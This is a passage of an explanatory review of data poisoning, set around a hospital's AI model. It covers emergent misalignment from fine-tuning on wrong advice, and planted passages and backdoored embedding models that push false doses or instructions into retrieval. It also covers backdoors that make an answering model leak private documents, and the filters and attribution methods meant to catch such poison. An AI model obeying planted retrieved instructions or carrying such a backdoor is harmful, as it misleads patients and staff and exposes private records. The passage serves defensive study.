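| 50 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 75 | 52 | 6 | 52 | 20 | 37 | 9 |
| 90 | 73 | 65 | 73 | 78 | 87 | 76 |

In Ouyang and colleagues' tables, dangerous answers were almost absent until half the data was wrong. For such answers, the tables don't support the abstract's claim that 10 to 25 per cent of wrong data "dramatically" harms performance. Answer quality fell at lower error rates. The original GPT-4o gave excellent answers to 89 of 100 finance questions, while the version trained on data with 10 per cent obvious errors gave only 16. It's unclear how much of that drop the errors caused, because the researchers didn't fine-tune a model on entirely correct data for comparison.

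The zeros for subtle errors may also be underestimates. A grader that misses a subtle mistake in tax law will mark a wrong answer as good, just as a human reviewer might miss it in the training data. In programming, 49 per cent of answers were poor or dangerous when nine in ten training examples were wrong, compared with 3 per cent when one in ten was wrong.

Training a model on wrong professional advice can also cause emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found this in versions of GPT-4o trained on incorrect health, legal or financial advice. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B, a newer open model, gave misaligned answers more than 40 per cent of the time after training on wrong advice about careers, cars or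 education.

Good data seems to suppress this effect when it makes up a large share of the training data. Ouyang and colleagues found no harmful answers to questions outside finance when at least half of the financial training data was correct. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports a similar result for six models trained half on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports and half on ordinary chat. Only one became significantly misaligned, and 18 per cent of its answers were misaligned. But neither experiment used a trigger, and Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can tie misalignment to a trigger instead of removing it.

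### How current are the models?

Much of this evidence comes from models that are small, old or both, and none of the training experiments used a leading model of 2026. The attacks with everyday medical words used models with at most about a billion parameters, and the pre-training study used models with 1.3 billion and 4 billion. The strongest models in the medical training experiments were GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 70B, both from 2024. OLMo 3 is more recent, but the version tested has only 7 billion parameters.

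Yang and colleagues found little sign that newer models resist false medical claims better than older ones, though greater medical knowledge might help a model do so. They judged Llama-3.3 70B more vulnerable than the Llama-2 models, and GPT-4o no more robust than GPT-4. Their table is less clear about the GPT models, since GPT-4o changed its vaccine and drug advice less than GPT-4 did.

False medical knowledge can reach patients by routes other than training data. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) argues that for systems already in use, instructions hidden in retrieved pages or clinical notes are often a more pressing danger than poisoned training data. Researchers have begun to test how models handle false knowledge supplied during use, and *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026) includes outdated guidelines among its test cases.

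## How does poisoning work on embeddings and document retrieval?

A hospital's AI assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation can recommend a wrong dose even if every example in its training data was correct. Its answers also depend on stored documents and on the embedding model used to search them. An attacker can plant false documents or poison the embedding model's training. An attacker can also poison the model that writes the answers so that it discloses the documents it receives.

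### From a question to a set of passages

The retriever compares the vector $q$ of a nurse's question with the vector $d$ of each stored passage, often by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

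Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a nurse asks what dose of a blood thinner to give a patient with kidney disease, and the question's vector is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. The system retrieves the two most similar passages.

| Passage | Vector | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted passage with a wrong dose | (8, 15) | 84 | 0.99 |
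| Monitoring patients on the drug | (5, 12) | 63 | 0.97 |
| Correct dose in kidney disease | (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 |
| Visitor parking | (12, −5) | 16 | 0.25 |

Only the retriever's two top-ranked passages go into the answering model's input. Without the planted passage, these are the advice on monitoring and the passage with the correct dose. The planted passage pushes the correct dose to third place, so it is left out of the input even though it is still in the database.

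Some retrievers rank passages by the dot product alone, which also grows with the length of a passage's vector. If the parking notice's vector were ten times as long, its cosine similarity would still be 0.25, but its dot product would be 160 and it would rank above every other passage.

### Getting a planted document retrieved and believed

A planted document has to reach the answering model and then sway its answer. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, tested only the first step. They used the embedding model's weights to search for 50-token strings whose vectors were as similar as possible to those of a group of sample questions. The resulting passages read unnaturally. They added these passages to a store of about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages and searched it with new questions. The table shows how often at least one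 planted passage was among the top 20 results.

| Embedding model | 1 planted passage (%) | 10 planted passages (%) | 50 planted passages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on web searches | 0.5 | 52.5 | 80.9 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 14.7 | 34.3 |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0 | 10.6 | 28.3 |
| DPR, trained on one dataset | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 |

With 500 planted passages, less than 0.02 per cent of the store, the attack worked on at least half of the questions for every model. The passages could also work in stores they were not made for. Fifty passages optimised on general questions reached the top 20 for 94.1 per cent of questions in a financial dataset. But passages made for one embedding model almost never worked on another and had no effect on keyword search, which ranks documents by the words they share with the question.

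Unnatural text that ranks highly rarely changes an answer. When Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) repeated this attack in *PoisonedRAG*, the answering model gave the attacker's chosen answer to only 1 to 3 per cent of questions. In their own attack, each planted text combined wording close to the question, so that the retriever would pick it, with a false statement supporting the attacker's answer. GPT-4 wrote the false statements, usually within three attempts. The attacker needed no access to the embedding model, the answering model or the other documents.

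The researchers chose 100 factual questions from each of three datasets and planted five texts for each question. The system also retrieved five texts per question. The table shows the results when PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, answered the questions.

| Question set | Honest texts in the store | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97 |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99 |
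| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91 |

The attack succeeded 88 to 99 per cent of the time across eight answering models, including GPT-4. Comparisons with simpler attacks show why the texts needed both parts. Texts that only repeated the question filled all five places but succeeded at most 6 per cent of the time. Texts with only the false statement took 48 per cent of the places on Natural Questions and succeeded 69 per cent of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the false statement was enough by itself because it closely resembled the question.

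Five planted texts competed for five retrieval places and took 96 per cent of those places on Natural Questions, so the answering model usually had no honest text to compare with the planted ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. An attacker could easily meet that condition for a rare drug, since the hospital may have only one passage that gives its dose.

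Researchers have also attacked a commercial product, NVIDIA's Chat with RTX, which answers questions about a user's own files. *Phantom* (2024) reports that planted text made it give biased opinions and reveal passages it had retrieved.

### Targeting a whole topic

Zou and colleagues assumed the attacker knew the exact question, but an outsider could only guess how a hospital's nurses phrase their questions. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge. They tested nine embedding models on a store of 8.8 million passages. Each planted passage began with a readable message from the attacker and ended with a string of tokens optimised to make the passage rank highly.

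An attacker who knew the question could get a single planted passage ranked first every time, on all nine models. An attacker who knew only the topic of the questions, such as Harry Potter, needed more passages. When ten were planted, making up about 0.0001 per cent of the store, at least one appeared in the top ten results for more than half of new questions on six of the nine models. An attacker targeting questions on any subject did much worse. Even with 100 planted passages, at least one appeared in the top ten for only 5 to 20 per cent of questions on most models.

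Questions about a narrow topic tend to have similar vectors, so one passage can be close to many of them. *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Clop and Teglia, 2024) reports the same pattern for planted documents written in ordinary prose. In a store of 3,633 medical documents, the planted documents ranked first for 63 per cent of questions about Alzheimer's disease but 14 per cent of questions about nutrition.

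Vulnerability also depends on the embedding model. With Contriever, a single planted passage reached the top ten for every question about a topic. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore warn that earlier studies, which often relied on Contriever, may be misleading about other models. This is less of a problem for PoisonedRAG, which used Contriever by default but succeeded 87 to 100 per cent of the time with ANCE. Models that rank by dot product were generally more vulnerable than those that use cosine similarity, likely in part because an attacker can raise a dot product by making the passage's vector longer, as in the parking example.

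More recent embedding models are not clearly safer. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that Qwen3-Embedding and GTE-ModernBERT were about as vulnerable to topic attacks as the nine main models were on average, and that Stella, with 1.5 billion parameters, was slightly more robust. Attackers needed the embedding model's weights for these attacks, but such weights are often public.

Keeping an embedding model's weights secret may not prevent poisoning. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, attacked OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which outsiders can use but not inspect. Ten planted passages in a store of 8 million reached the top ten results for most new questions about Harry Potter. This was a small demonstration on one topic, and it measured only retrieval, not whether an answering model would repeat the planted message.

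### Keeping false documents out of the answer

Every attack described so far requires the attacker to add text to the store, so the most direct defence is to restrict who can do that. The hospital could let only its senior pharmacists publish passages about doses, and give the assistant read-only access to the store. These restrictions would stop most outsiders, but not someone who steals a pharmacist's password. They also can't protect a store that automatically copies pages from the public web.

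*RAGPoison* (2025), a post by the security company Snyk, describes a poisoned vector database as a source of persistent prompt injection. An attacker has to plant an instruction only once, and it can then affect every later conversation that retrieves it. Direct access to the database is more dangerous than permission to upload documents, because the database stores text and vectors separately and an intruder could pair a harmful text with a vector that didn't come from it. The hospital could detect this by recomputing the vectors from the stored texts and looking for mismatches.

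Checking a document's source adds some protection. OWASP recommends tracking where data comes from and keeping versions of it. The hospital could label each passage in its store with the name of the person who approved it, and set the retriever to ignore unapproved passages when a question concerns a dose. This rule would exclude an unapproved passage however persuasive or well optimised it was. But the rule fails if the approver misses the error, or if someone has altered a source that the hospital trusts.

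Filtering documents by their wording is less reliable. A filter for unnatural language catches passages like those Zhong and colleagues made. It also worked against Ben-Tov and Sharif's standard attack, but versions they adapted to the filter kept most of the attack's success. The texts in PoisonedRAG were largely fluent, and Zou and colleagues found such filters inadequate against them. Keyword search would probably still retrieve those texts, because they share so many words with the question.

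Another defence is to have the model answer from each retrieved document separately and then combine the answers. Clop and Teglia describe a method by Xiang and colleagues that does this and guarantees a safe result as long as the retriever returns only a limited number of poisoned documents. Suppose the retriever finds four accurate passages that give a dose of 5 mg and one planted passage that gives 50 mg. If the model reads all five together, forceful wording in the planted passage might sway its answer, but a simple vote among separate answers would favour 5 mg by four to one.

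The same vote would fail against PoisonedRAG, where nearly all five passages came from the attacker. It would also fail for a rare drug if the system retrieved two planted passages and only one genuine one. Clop and Teglia point out that the method can weaken answers when the system needs to combine several documents, or when only one document contains the answer. The system must also run the model five times instead of once, then combine the results.

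### False pairs in the embedding model's training data

The hospital might fine-tune its embedding model so that it recognises local abbreviations or drug names. The training data consists of questions paired with passages that answer them. Training typically minimises a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for placing a question's vector closer to its matching passage than to other passages:

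$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\frac{e^{s(q,d^{+})/\tau}}{e^{s(q,d^{+})/\tau}+\sum_{d^{-}}e^{s(q,d^{-})/\tau}}$$

The function $s$ measures the similarity between a question $q$ and a passage. The matching passage is $d^{+}$, and each $d^{-}$ is a passage treated as wrong for that question in training. The temperature $\tau$ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

Suppose a question has a similarity of 0.8 to the correct passage and 0.2 to a planted one, and $\tau$ is 0.1. With the correct pairing, the fraction is 0.9975 and the loss is 0.0025, so training on this example barely changes the model. If an attacker instead pairs the question with the planted passage and the correct passage serves as the wrong answer, the fraction drops to 0.0025 and the loss rises to 6.0. The slope of the loss with respect to the labelled pair's similarity becomes about 400 times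 as large, so training turns the question's vector sharply towards the planted passage and away from the correct one. The vectors of similar questions are likely to move the same way.

The correct passage can easily end up as a wrong answer in training. Developers often include "hard negatives", passages that resemble the question but aren't labeled as matches. If the attacker labels the planted passage as the match instead of the correct one, the correct passage becomes an obvious candidate for a hard negative.

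Clop and Teglia used false pairs to tie a topic to one planted document, which contained an instruction to show users a link or an advertisement. After fine-tuning, the document ranked first for 97 to 100 per cent of questions about the topic. When they planted documents without poisoning the training data, the documents ranked first for 6 to 63 per cent of questions, depending on the topic and the store.

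A developer who tested the embedding model on other questions would have seen an improvement. In the medical store, the top result was relevant for 48 per cent of questions before fine-tuning, 52 per cent after clean fine-tuning, and 51 or 52 per cent after poisoned fine-tuning.

Whether the user saw the link or advertisement depended on the answering model. Llama-3 followed the planted instruction for 95 to 100 per cent of questions about the topic, and adding more clean text made little difference. For Vicuna, an older model, the success rate on Alzheimer's questions in the medical store fell from 75 to 17 per cent as the number of retrieved documents rose from three to ten, because the additional clean text diluted the instruction.

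An attacker can also poison the training pairs while keeping each question paired with its correct passage. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) added grammatical mistakes to both the question and the passage in 20 per cent of the pairs, which taught the embedding model to match mistakes with mistakes. They then added 10,000 passages containing mistakes to a store of 21 million (0.048 per cent). A user who made a mistake in a question could unknowingly set off the backdoor.

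At least one of the attacker's passages reached the top five for 9 to 52 per cent of questions containing mistakes, depending on the dataset, compared with less than 1.5 per cent of questions without mistakes. The attack was weaker than Clop and Teglia's and required far more planted text, but its training pairs would pass a check on whether each passage answered its question.

The choice of wrong answers in training strongly affected the attack's success. On one dataset, the attack succeeded 3.5 per cent of the time when the wrong answers were passages belonging to other questions in the same batch, and 59.9 per cent of the time when they were all hard negatives. Some of the other passages in a batch contained mistakes, so training also taught the model to keep unrelated passages with mistakes apart. The hard negatives were nearly all free of mistakes, so they did little to correct the false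 rule. Using only hard negatives also made the attack easier to notice, because 14.5 per cent of questions without mistakes then retrieved one of the attacker's passages.

Zhong and colleagues found that planted passages rarely work on a second embedding model, so one possible defence is for the hospital to search with two unrelated embedding models and trust only the passages that both rank highly. This might expose both optimised strings and a poisoned retriever. It would probably do little against PoisonedRAG, whose texts worked with three embedding models that the attacker had no access to.

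### A malicious retriever and an untouched document store

A poisoned embedding model can do harm even if every document being searched is genuine. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, studied a search agent, which decides what to look up and when to stop searching and answer. The attacker publishes a poisoned embedding model, and the victim's unmodified agent uses it to search a trustworthy collection of documents.

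The researchers fine-tuned two embedding models on 27,500 clean examples and 2,752 poisoned ones (9.1 per cent of the total). The poisoned examples paired passages of little relevance with questions that contained a trigger. The agent writes a new query for each search, but the system adds the user's original question to it, so the trigger is present in every search.

Xu and colleagues tested the agent on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. They scored each answer with a version of F1 that compares its words with those of the correct answer. The trigger lowered this score by 18.8 to 30.9 points. On HotpotQA, the score fell from between 51 and 56 per cent to about 25 or 26. Without the trigger, the poisoned models scored within 2 points of the originals, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the attack.

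One trigger was a common word. Xu and colleagues also collected 90 ordinary questions that happened to contain it. Scores on these questions were 13.9 to 34.7 points lower with the poisoned models than with the originals, so users could activate the backdoor by accident.

The same approach can force one genuine document on the agent. The researchers chose an article about an Italian cathedral, and for at least 99.8 per cent of questions with the trigger, the retriever returned it in every search the agent made. The agent searched about one extra time per question, but its scores still fell by 22.5 to 30.1 points. In another version, the retriever favoured passages that kept the agent searching. At its strongest setting, this raised the number of searches by 78 to 88 per cent and the time per answer by 80 to 126 per cent, and made the answers worse.

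Restricting write access and checking sources can't stop this attack, because it doesn't use false documents. Answering from each document separately doesn't help either, because the documents that contain the answer may never reach the model. Xu and colleagues also found that further training on clean data left the backdoor almost intact, and that an attacker could make a poisoned retriever harder for detection tools to recognise. A developer's best protection is probably to get the embedding model from a trusted source. Comparing its search results with those of another model might also help, but only if some of the questions contain the trigger.

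### An answering model that gives the documents away

The documents themselves may be the attacker's target. In *RAGLeak* (2026), Chen, Cheng and colleagues consider an attacker who fine-tunes an answering model and offers it to organisations with private documents. Once a victim installs it, the attacker sends the system a question containing a trigger. The retriever finds relevant documents as usual, and the model returns them in a disguised form that the attacker can decode. The attacker needs no prior knowledge of the retriever or the documents.

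The researchers tested three models of about 3 billion parameters on medical conversations, company emails and computer code. They poisoned 40 per cent of the fine-tuning data. They counted an attack as successful if the overlap between the recovered text and the retrieved documents exceeded 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column of the table shows how often ordinary answers from unpoisoned models passed the same threshold.

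| Private documents | Qwen2.5-3B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B (%) | Ministral-3-3B (%) | Unpoisoned models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | 100 | 95 | 91 | 0–1 |
| Company emails | 73 | 61 | 58 | 0 |
| Computer code | 87 | 88 | 86 | 40–44 |

The results for code overstate the backdoor's effect, since a program written from retrieved examples would resemble them even without a backdoor. The medical results are the most worrying, because the unpoisoned models hardly ever disclosed the conversations.

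In the researchers' tests, software that compares a model's output with the retrieved documents stopped every attack by a backdoor that copied documents word for word. But none of the three detectors they tried lowered RAGLeak's success rate by more than 10 percentage points. After further fine-tuning on clean data, RAGLeak still succeeded 54 to 100 per cent of the time.

A malicious freelancer could hardly supply 40 per cent of a hospital's training data, and the attack was much weaker at low poisoning rates, so the risk is mainly to organisations that download a finished model or adapter, or pay someone else to fine-tune one. The attacker also needs to be able to query the system, so an assistant that only hospital staff can use is less exposed than one on a public website.

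The hospital could limit the damage by checking permissions before retrieval. If the retriever searches only documents the user is already allowed to read, a poisoned model can't reveal any others. This would protect patients' records from an outsider, but not from a staff member who has legitimate access and wants to copy records without leaving recognisable text in the output. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the full range of access controls.

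*Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (2024) describes an earlier attack of this kind on Gemma-2B, a small Google model. As a side effect, the poisoned model became more vulnerable to ordinary prompt injection. On a medical dataset, three standard injection attacks that didn't contain the trigger succeeded 0.2 to 1.0 per cent of the time on the original model and 16.0 to 19.4 per cent on the poisoned one. The poisoned model had apparently become generally more likely to repeat retrieved text. A hospital with access to the original model could test for such an increase in vulnerability.

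### Does a document store make errors easier to correct?

OWASP advises developers to keep information supplied by users in a vector database, so that they can correct it without retraining the whole model. This works for a planted document once the hospital has identified it. In the blood thinner example, deleting the planted passage immediately returns the correct dose to the top two results.

The hospital still has to find the passage, which is easier if it records which passages the model received for each answer. A pharmacist who spots a wrong dose can then trace it to a document. But the attacker may have planted several copies. If the hospital deleted one of PoisonedRAG's five texts, the other four could still outnumber a genuine passage that replaced it. If the store copies material from a website, the next update could also restore the deleted text.

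Errors can also spread within the store. If the assistant repeats the wrong dose in 30 discharge letters and the hospital adds them to its searchable records, deleting the original passage leaves the error in all 30 letters. A check on their source would not flag them, because they are on genuine hospital letterhead.

Deleting documents doesn't repair a poisoned embedding model, and in Xu and colleagues' attack there is no false document to delete. In Clop and Teglia's attack, removing the planted document would stop its instructions from reaching the answering model, but the false association would remain in the embedding model. Their fine-tuning changed how the model embeds questions but not how it embeds documents, so if an attacker re-uploaded the same text, it would get the same vector and probably rank first again.

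The hospital would have to replace the embedding model and recompute every stored vector, because vectors from different models aren't comparable. That could be a large job for a store of several million passages, but it doesn't require retraining the answering model. If the answering model is the poisoned component, as in RAGLeak, no change to the database will fix it. Removing the private documents would prevent further leaks but leave the assistant without the information it needs.

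Moving user corrections from training data to a database also removes the chance to review them between rounds of fine-tuning, because a new passage can affect answers as soon as the database indexes it. The hospital could hold each upload until a pharmacist approves it and use a faster procedure for urgent safety notices.

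## Can poisoned training data be caught before it is used?

An expert such as a pharmacist can check a few new documents a day, but a fine-tuning dataset may contain 100,000 examples, so developers rely mostly on software to screen it. A filter catches poisoned examples only if they have a feature it is designed to detect, such as odd wording or openly harmful content. Developers can also rewrite every example before training, or control and record where the data comes from.

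### Filters for unusual text

A perplexity filter removes text to which a language model gives a low probability. For a text of $T$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of token number $t$, given the tokens before it. If every token in a ten-token question has a probability of 0.2, the perplexity is 5. Suppose an attacker replaces one token with a rare string that has a probability of 0.00001, and the others stay the same. The perplexity rises to 13.5, and a filter with a threshold of 10 removes the question. In a 100-token question, the same string raises the perplexity only to 5.5. ONION, the filter that worked well against nonsense words in film reviews, avoids this problem by scoring each word separately.

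Many attacks contain no odd wording to detect. A topic or an everyday medical word can serve as a trigger. In a sentence about doses, "50 mg" is about as probable as "5 mg". An attacker can also poison preference data without changing any text, by swapping which response is marked as preferred.

Another kind of filter compares how often each word appears in the suspect dataset and in a reference dataset. Draganov and colleagues, whose Phantom Transfer attack hides a teacher model's preference in harmless-looking answers, tested such a filter. It should work well against a crude advertisement. If a painkiller's brand name appears in 50 of the hospital's letters and in none of another hospital's, the ratio between the two frequencies is very high. The filter has much less to count in Phantom Transfer's published answers, because they don't mention the target.

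Some filters look for outliers among embeddings instead. One of them, Spectral Signatures, converts each example into a vector $h_i$, subtracts the average vector $\mu$, and finds the direction $v$ in which the vectors vary most. It then gives each example a score:

$$s_i = \left((h_i-\mu)\cdot v\right)^2$$

The developer removes the examples with the highest scores. This works if the poisoned examples are numerous and distinctive enough to determine the direction $v$. Ten poisoned letters among 100,000 examples probably won't determine $v$, which is more likely to reflect an ordinary difference, such as the one between letters and questions about drugs.

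Draganov and colleagues tried four filters of this type, and none stopped Phantom Transfer. Nearly all of their datasets contained only poisoned answers, so the filters had no clean majority to compare the poison against. They also trained a classifier on labelled examples from four poisoned datasets and a clean one. It identified the right dataset about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

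### Language models as judges

A developer can use a language model to check every example and flag the suspicious ones. Because the model evaluates meaning, it can catch fluent text that a perplexity filter would pass. But it needs medical knowledge to recognise a wrong dose, and a letter that recommends a common painkiller looks suspicious only if the model has evidence that many other letters recommend the same brand.

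Draganov and colleagues looked for patterns across examples by having GPT-5.1-mini read 1,000 examples, list suspicious themes, and then remove every example in the dataset that matched one. This could expose an attack that affects much of the data, but if only ten of 100,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of containing any of them.

Phantom Transfer also survived the filtering model that had been given details of the attack and its target. The researchers found that their best-informed defences stopped two other published attacks, so a poor filter doesn't explain this result. Most guard models also failed to detect the poisoning in Boisvert and colleagues' agent records.

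Judges do much better when the bad content is visible. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model fine-tuned on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.72 per cent of the time. The researchers then had Gemini 3 Flash score all the examples and removed the 6,000 with the worst scores, which included 97.3 per cent of the risky advice. When they fine-tuned the model on the rest, the misaligned answers disappeared.

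### When ten examples in 100,000 are poisoned

Half of the data in that test was bad, which makes a filter look more precise than it would be in practice. Suppose that 10 of a hospital's 100,000 examples are poisoned and that a filter catches nine of them. The number of clean examples it discards depends on its false-positive rate, the share of clean examples it flags by mistake:

$$\text{clean examples discarded} = \text{false-positive rate} \times 99{,}990$$

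The table uses three rates. Draganov and colleagues set their basic word-count filter to 5 per cent, Rosser and Lee's judge removed 163 of 6,000 ordinary conversations (2.7 per cent), and the last rate is hypothetical.

| False-positive rate (%) | Clean examples discarded | Poisoned examples discarded | Poisoned share of everything discarded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,000 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 2.7 | 2,717 | 9 | 0.33 |
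| 0.1 | 100 | 9 | 8.3 |

A pharmacist who spent two minutes on each example flagged at the 5 per cent rate would take about 167 hours to review them all and would find nine bad ones. The hospital could instead delete all 5,009. Losing 5 per cent of the data would do little harm if the losses were random, but a filter for unusual text will tend to delete examples about rare drugs and uncommon conditions, and the hospital may have few of those examples.

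The one remaining poisoned example would probably be harmless, since the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied needed dozens of them. But an attacker who expected a filter that catches 90 per cent could submit 500 examples to get 50 through. A better-informed attacker could test examples against the same filter and submit only those that pass.

The developer also has to decide how many examples to remove. Rosser and Lee removed 6,000 because they knew that 6,000 were bad, but a hospital wouldn't know whether its data contained ten poisoned examples or none.

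### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

Attribution methods start with something the model does and estimate which training examples caused it. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes the usual approach as ranking examples by how much removing them or giving them more weight would change the model's response to one test prompt. The developer therefore has to train a trial model first, but can still find the poison before training the version that staff will use.

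A simple method compares gradients, which describe how the loss changes as the weights change. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on training example $i$, and $g_{\text{test}}$ the gradient of the loss on a response that contains the unwanted behaviour. A small training step of size $\eta$ on example $i$ changes the loss on that response by about

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{test}}\cdot g_i$$

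Suppose the response advertises a painkiller and its gradient is (3, 4). A poisoned letter with the gradient (2, 1) gives a dot product of 10, so training on it lowers the loss on the response and makes the advertisement more likely. An ordinary letter with the gradient (−4, 3) gives zero, so training on it has no effect on the response. Real gradients have millions or billions of numbers. EK-FAC, a more elaborate method, also accounts for how the slope of the loss changes as the weights change.

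*Concept Influence* criticises the usual way of tracing a bad response to training examples, because scores for individual examples reveal little about the theme that connects them and a single test prompt can bias the result. Backdoors are a further problem, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger has no bad response to trace.

Rosser and Lee compared several detection methods on their mixture of risky financial advice and ordinary conversations. Their probe was a simple classifier that recognised misaligned text from a model's activations. Their activation method selected training examples on which fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations in the same direction as it had on questions that brought out the misaligned behaviour. They used each method to remove 6,000 examples.

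| Method | Risky advice removed (%) | Ordinary conversations removed | Misaligned answers after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 0 | 18.72 |
| Random | 50.3 | 2,981 | 13.94 |
| EK-FAC | 70.8 | 1,751 | 12.15 |
| Activation | 67.6 | 1,942 | 6.14 |
| Probe | 76.4 | 1,417 | 2.65 |
| Language model as judge | 97.3 | 163 | 0.00 |

EK-FAC needed the most computation, about two hours on eight high-end processors, yet it reduced misalignment only slightly more than removing examples at random. It removed slightly more of the risky advice than the activation method did, but the model retrained on the remaining data gave twice as many misaligned answers. The share of bad examples that a filter catches therefore does not reliably predict how the retrained model will behave.

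The same methods mostly failed on behaviours that came from ordinary training data. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviours it appeared to pick up, such as using bold type, leaning liberal, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10 or 25 per cent of examples that seemed most responsible. This clearly worked better than removing examples at random for only one behaviour, refusing harmful requests. About 0.2 per cent of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", but removing 10 per cent of the data didn't reduce how often the model produced such phrases. The model also kept using bold type after the researchers removed it from all the training data.

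Training on coding problems alone produced many of the same habits. Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already learned to play an assistant with these habits, and that almost any fine-tuning on conversations led it to play that role. Engels and Nanda list other possible reasons why filtering fails, including examples that show a trait too faintly for a filter to detect.

Rosser and Lee's results don't establish that filtering fails against poison, because nobody had planted these habits and the two used only a small sample of the usual training data. The financial advice is closer to an attack, and the judge worked in that case. But a developer who deletes every example that shows an unwanted behaviour still has to retrain the model and test it.

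The trial model also needs to be trained on the full mixture of data, because some backdoors form only when clean data is present (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, 2026).

### Finding a hidden theme

Most attribution methods require the user to know what to look for. In *GhostBusters*, published on 26 November 2026, Rosser and colleagues tried to find the hidden preference in Phantom Transfer datasets without that knowledge. The results here come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a summary written by an AI model.

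The researchers used 4,000 poisoned answers, each with a clean counterpart, and Gemma 3 12B as both teacher and student. Their method, GradDiff, takes no description of the target. Its name suggests that it compares gradients, which could reveal a tendency too weak to notice in any one answer if it pushes the weights in the same direction thousands of times. GradDiff produced labels for the themes it found in the four datasets:

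| Hidden target | Theme that GradDiff found |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | British spelling |
| Catholicism | Devotional language |
| Ronald Reagan | US politics |
| Stalin | Soviet history |

According to Barlark, the researchers thought the labels from a rival method, ActDiff, were less clearly connected to the targets.

These labels can suggest tampering but don't prove it. A dataset written by British nurses would also contain British spelling, and an auditor who saw only that label might reasonably ignore it. Devotional language in a dataset of everyday instructions would be harder to explain.

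In a second experiment, the researchers knew the target and tried to weaken the preference. They replaced 1 per cent of the poisoned documents with their clean counterparts and measured how often the retrained student mentioned the target. MAGIC is an existing attribution method, and SwapMagic is the researchers' own.

| How the researchers chose the documents | Mentions of the target (%) |
|---|---|
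| No replacement | 63 |
| At random | 61 |
| Language model as judge | 54 |
| MAGIC | 37 |
| SwapMagic | 31 |

One per cent of 4,000 documents is only 40, so halving the mentions is a large effect. Those 40 documents may not have carried half of the poison, because a well-chosen clean document can counteract the poison that remains. Replacing documents generally worked better than deleting them, and even random replacement helped a little.

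An attacker could use the same method in reverse. When the researchers used SwapMagic to replace half of a clean dataset with poisoned documents, the student mentioned the target 66 per cent of the time, slightly more than after training on entirely poisoned data. The rate was 9 per cent when the documents were chosen with MAGIC and zero when they were chosen at random.

Rosser and colleagues reported that the methods were slow and expensive, and might be difficult to apply to the largest models. They also reported that Phantom Transfer is an unusually easy test, because the effect of changing its data is simpler to estimate, and that preliminary results in more realistic settings were negative. A hospital would also lack clean counterparts for its suspicious documents, although it could have a trusted model write some.

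### Rewriting every example

A developer who can't identify the poisoned examples could rewrite every training example and fine-tune on the rewritten data. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) use a language model to do the rewriting. For each training example, an embedding model finds the three most similar texts in a collection of harmless ones. The rewriting model receives the example, these three texts, and an instruction to remove any malicious intent.

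The researchers offer a proof that the harmless texts make a harmless result more likely. It treats the rewriting model as if it were choosing between a benign and a malicious way of continuing. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{benign}\mid \text{texts})}{P(\text{malicious}\mid \text{texts})} = \frac{P(\text{texts}\mid\text{benign})}{P(\text{texts}\mid\text{malicious})}\times\frac{P(\text{benign})}{P(\text{malicious})}$$

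Suppose the model would choose the benign way 60 per cent of the time without the texts, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the texts are twice as likely in the benign case, the odds double to 3 to 1 and the probability rises to 75 per cent. The proof assumes that the texts are more likely in the benign case and that they affect the output only through this choice. It therefore explains why the method might work, but experiments are needed to measure how well it works.

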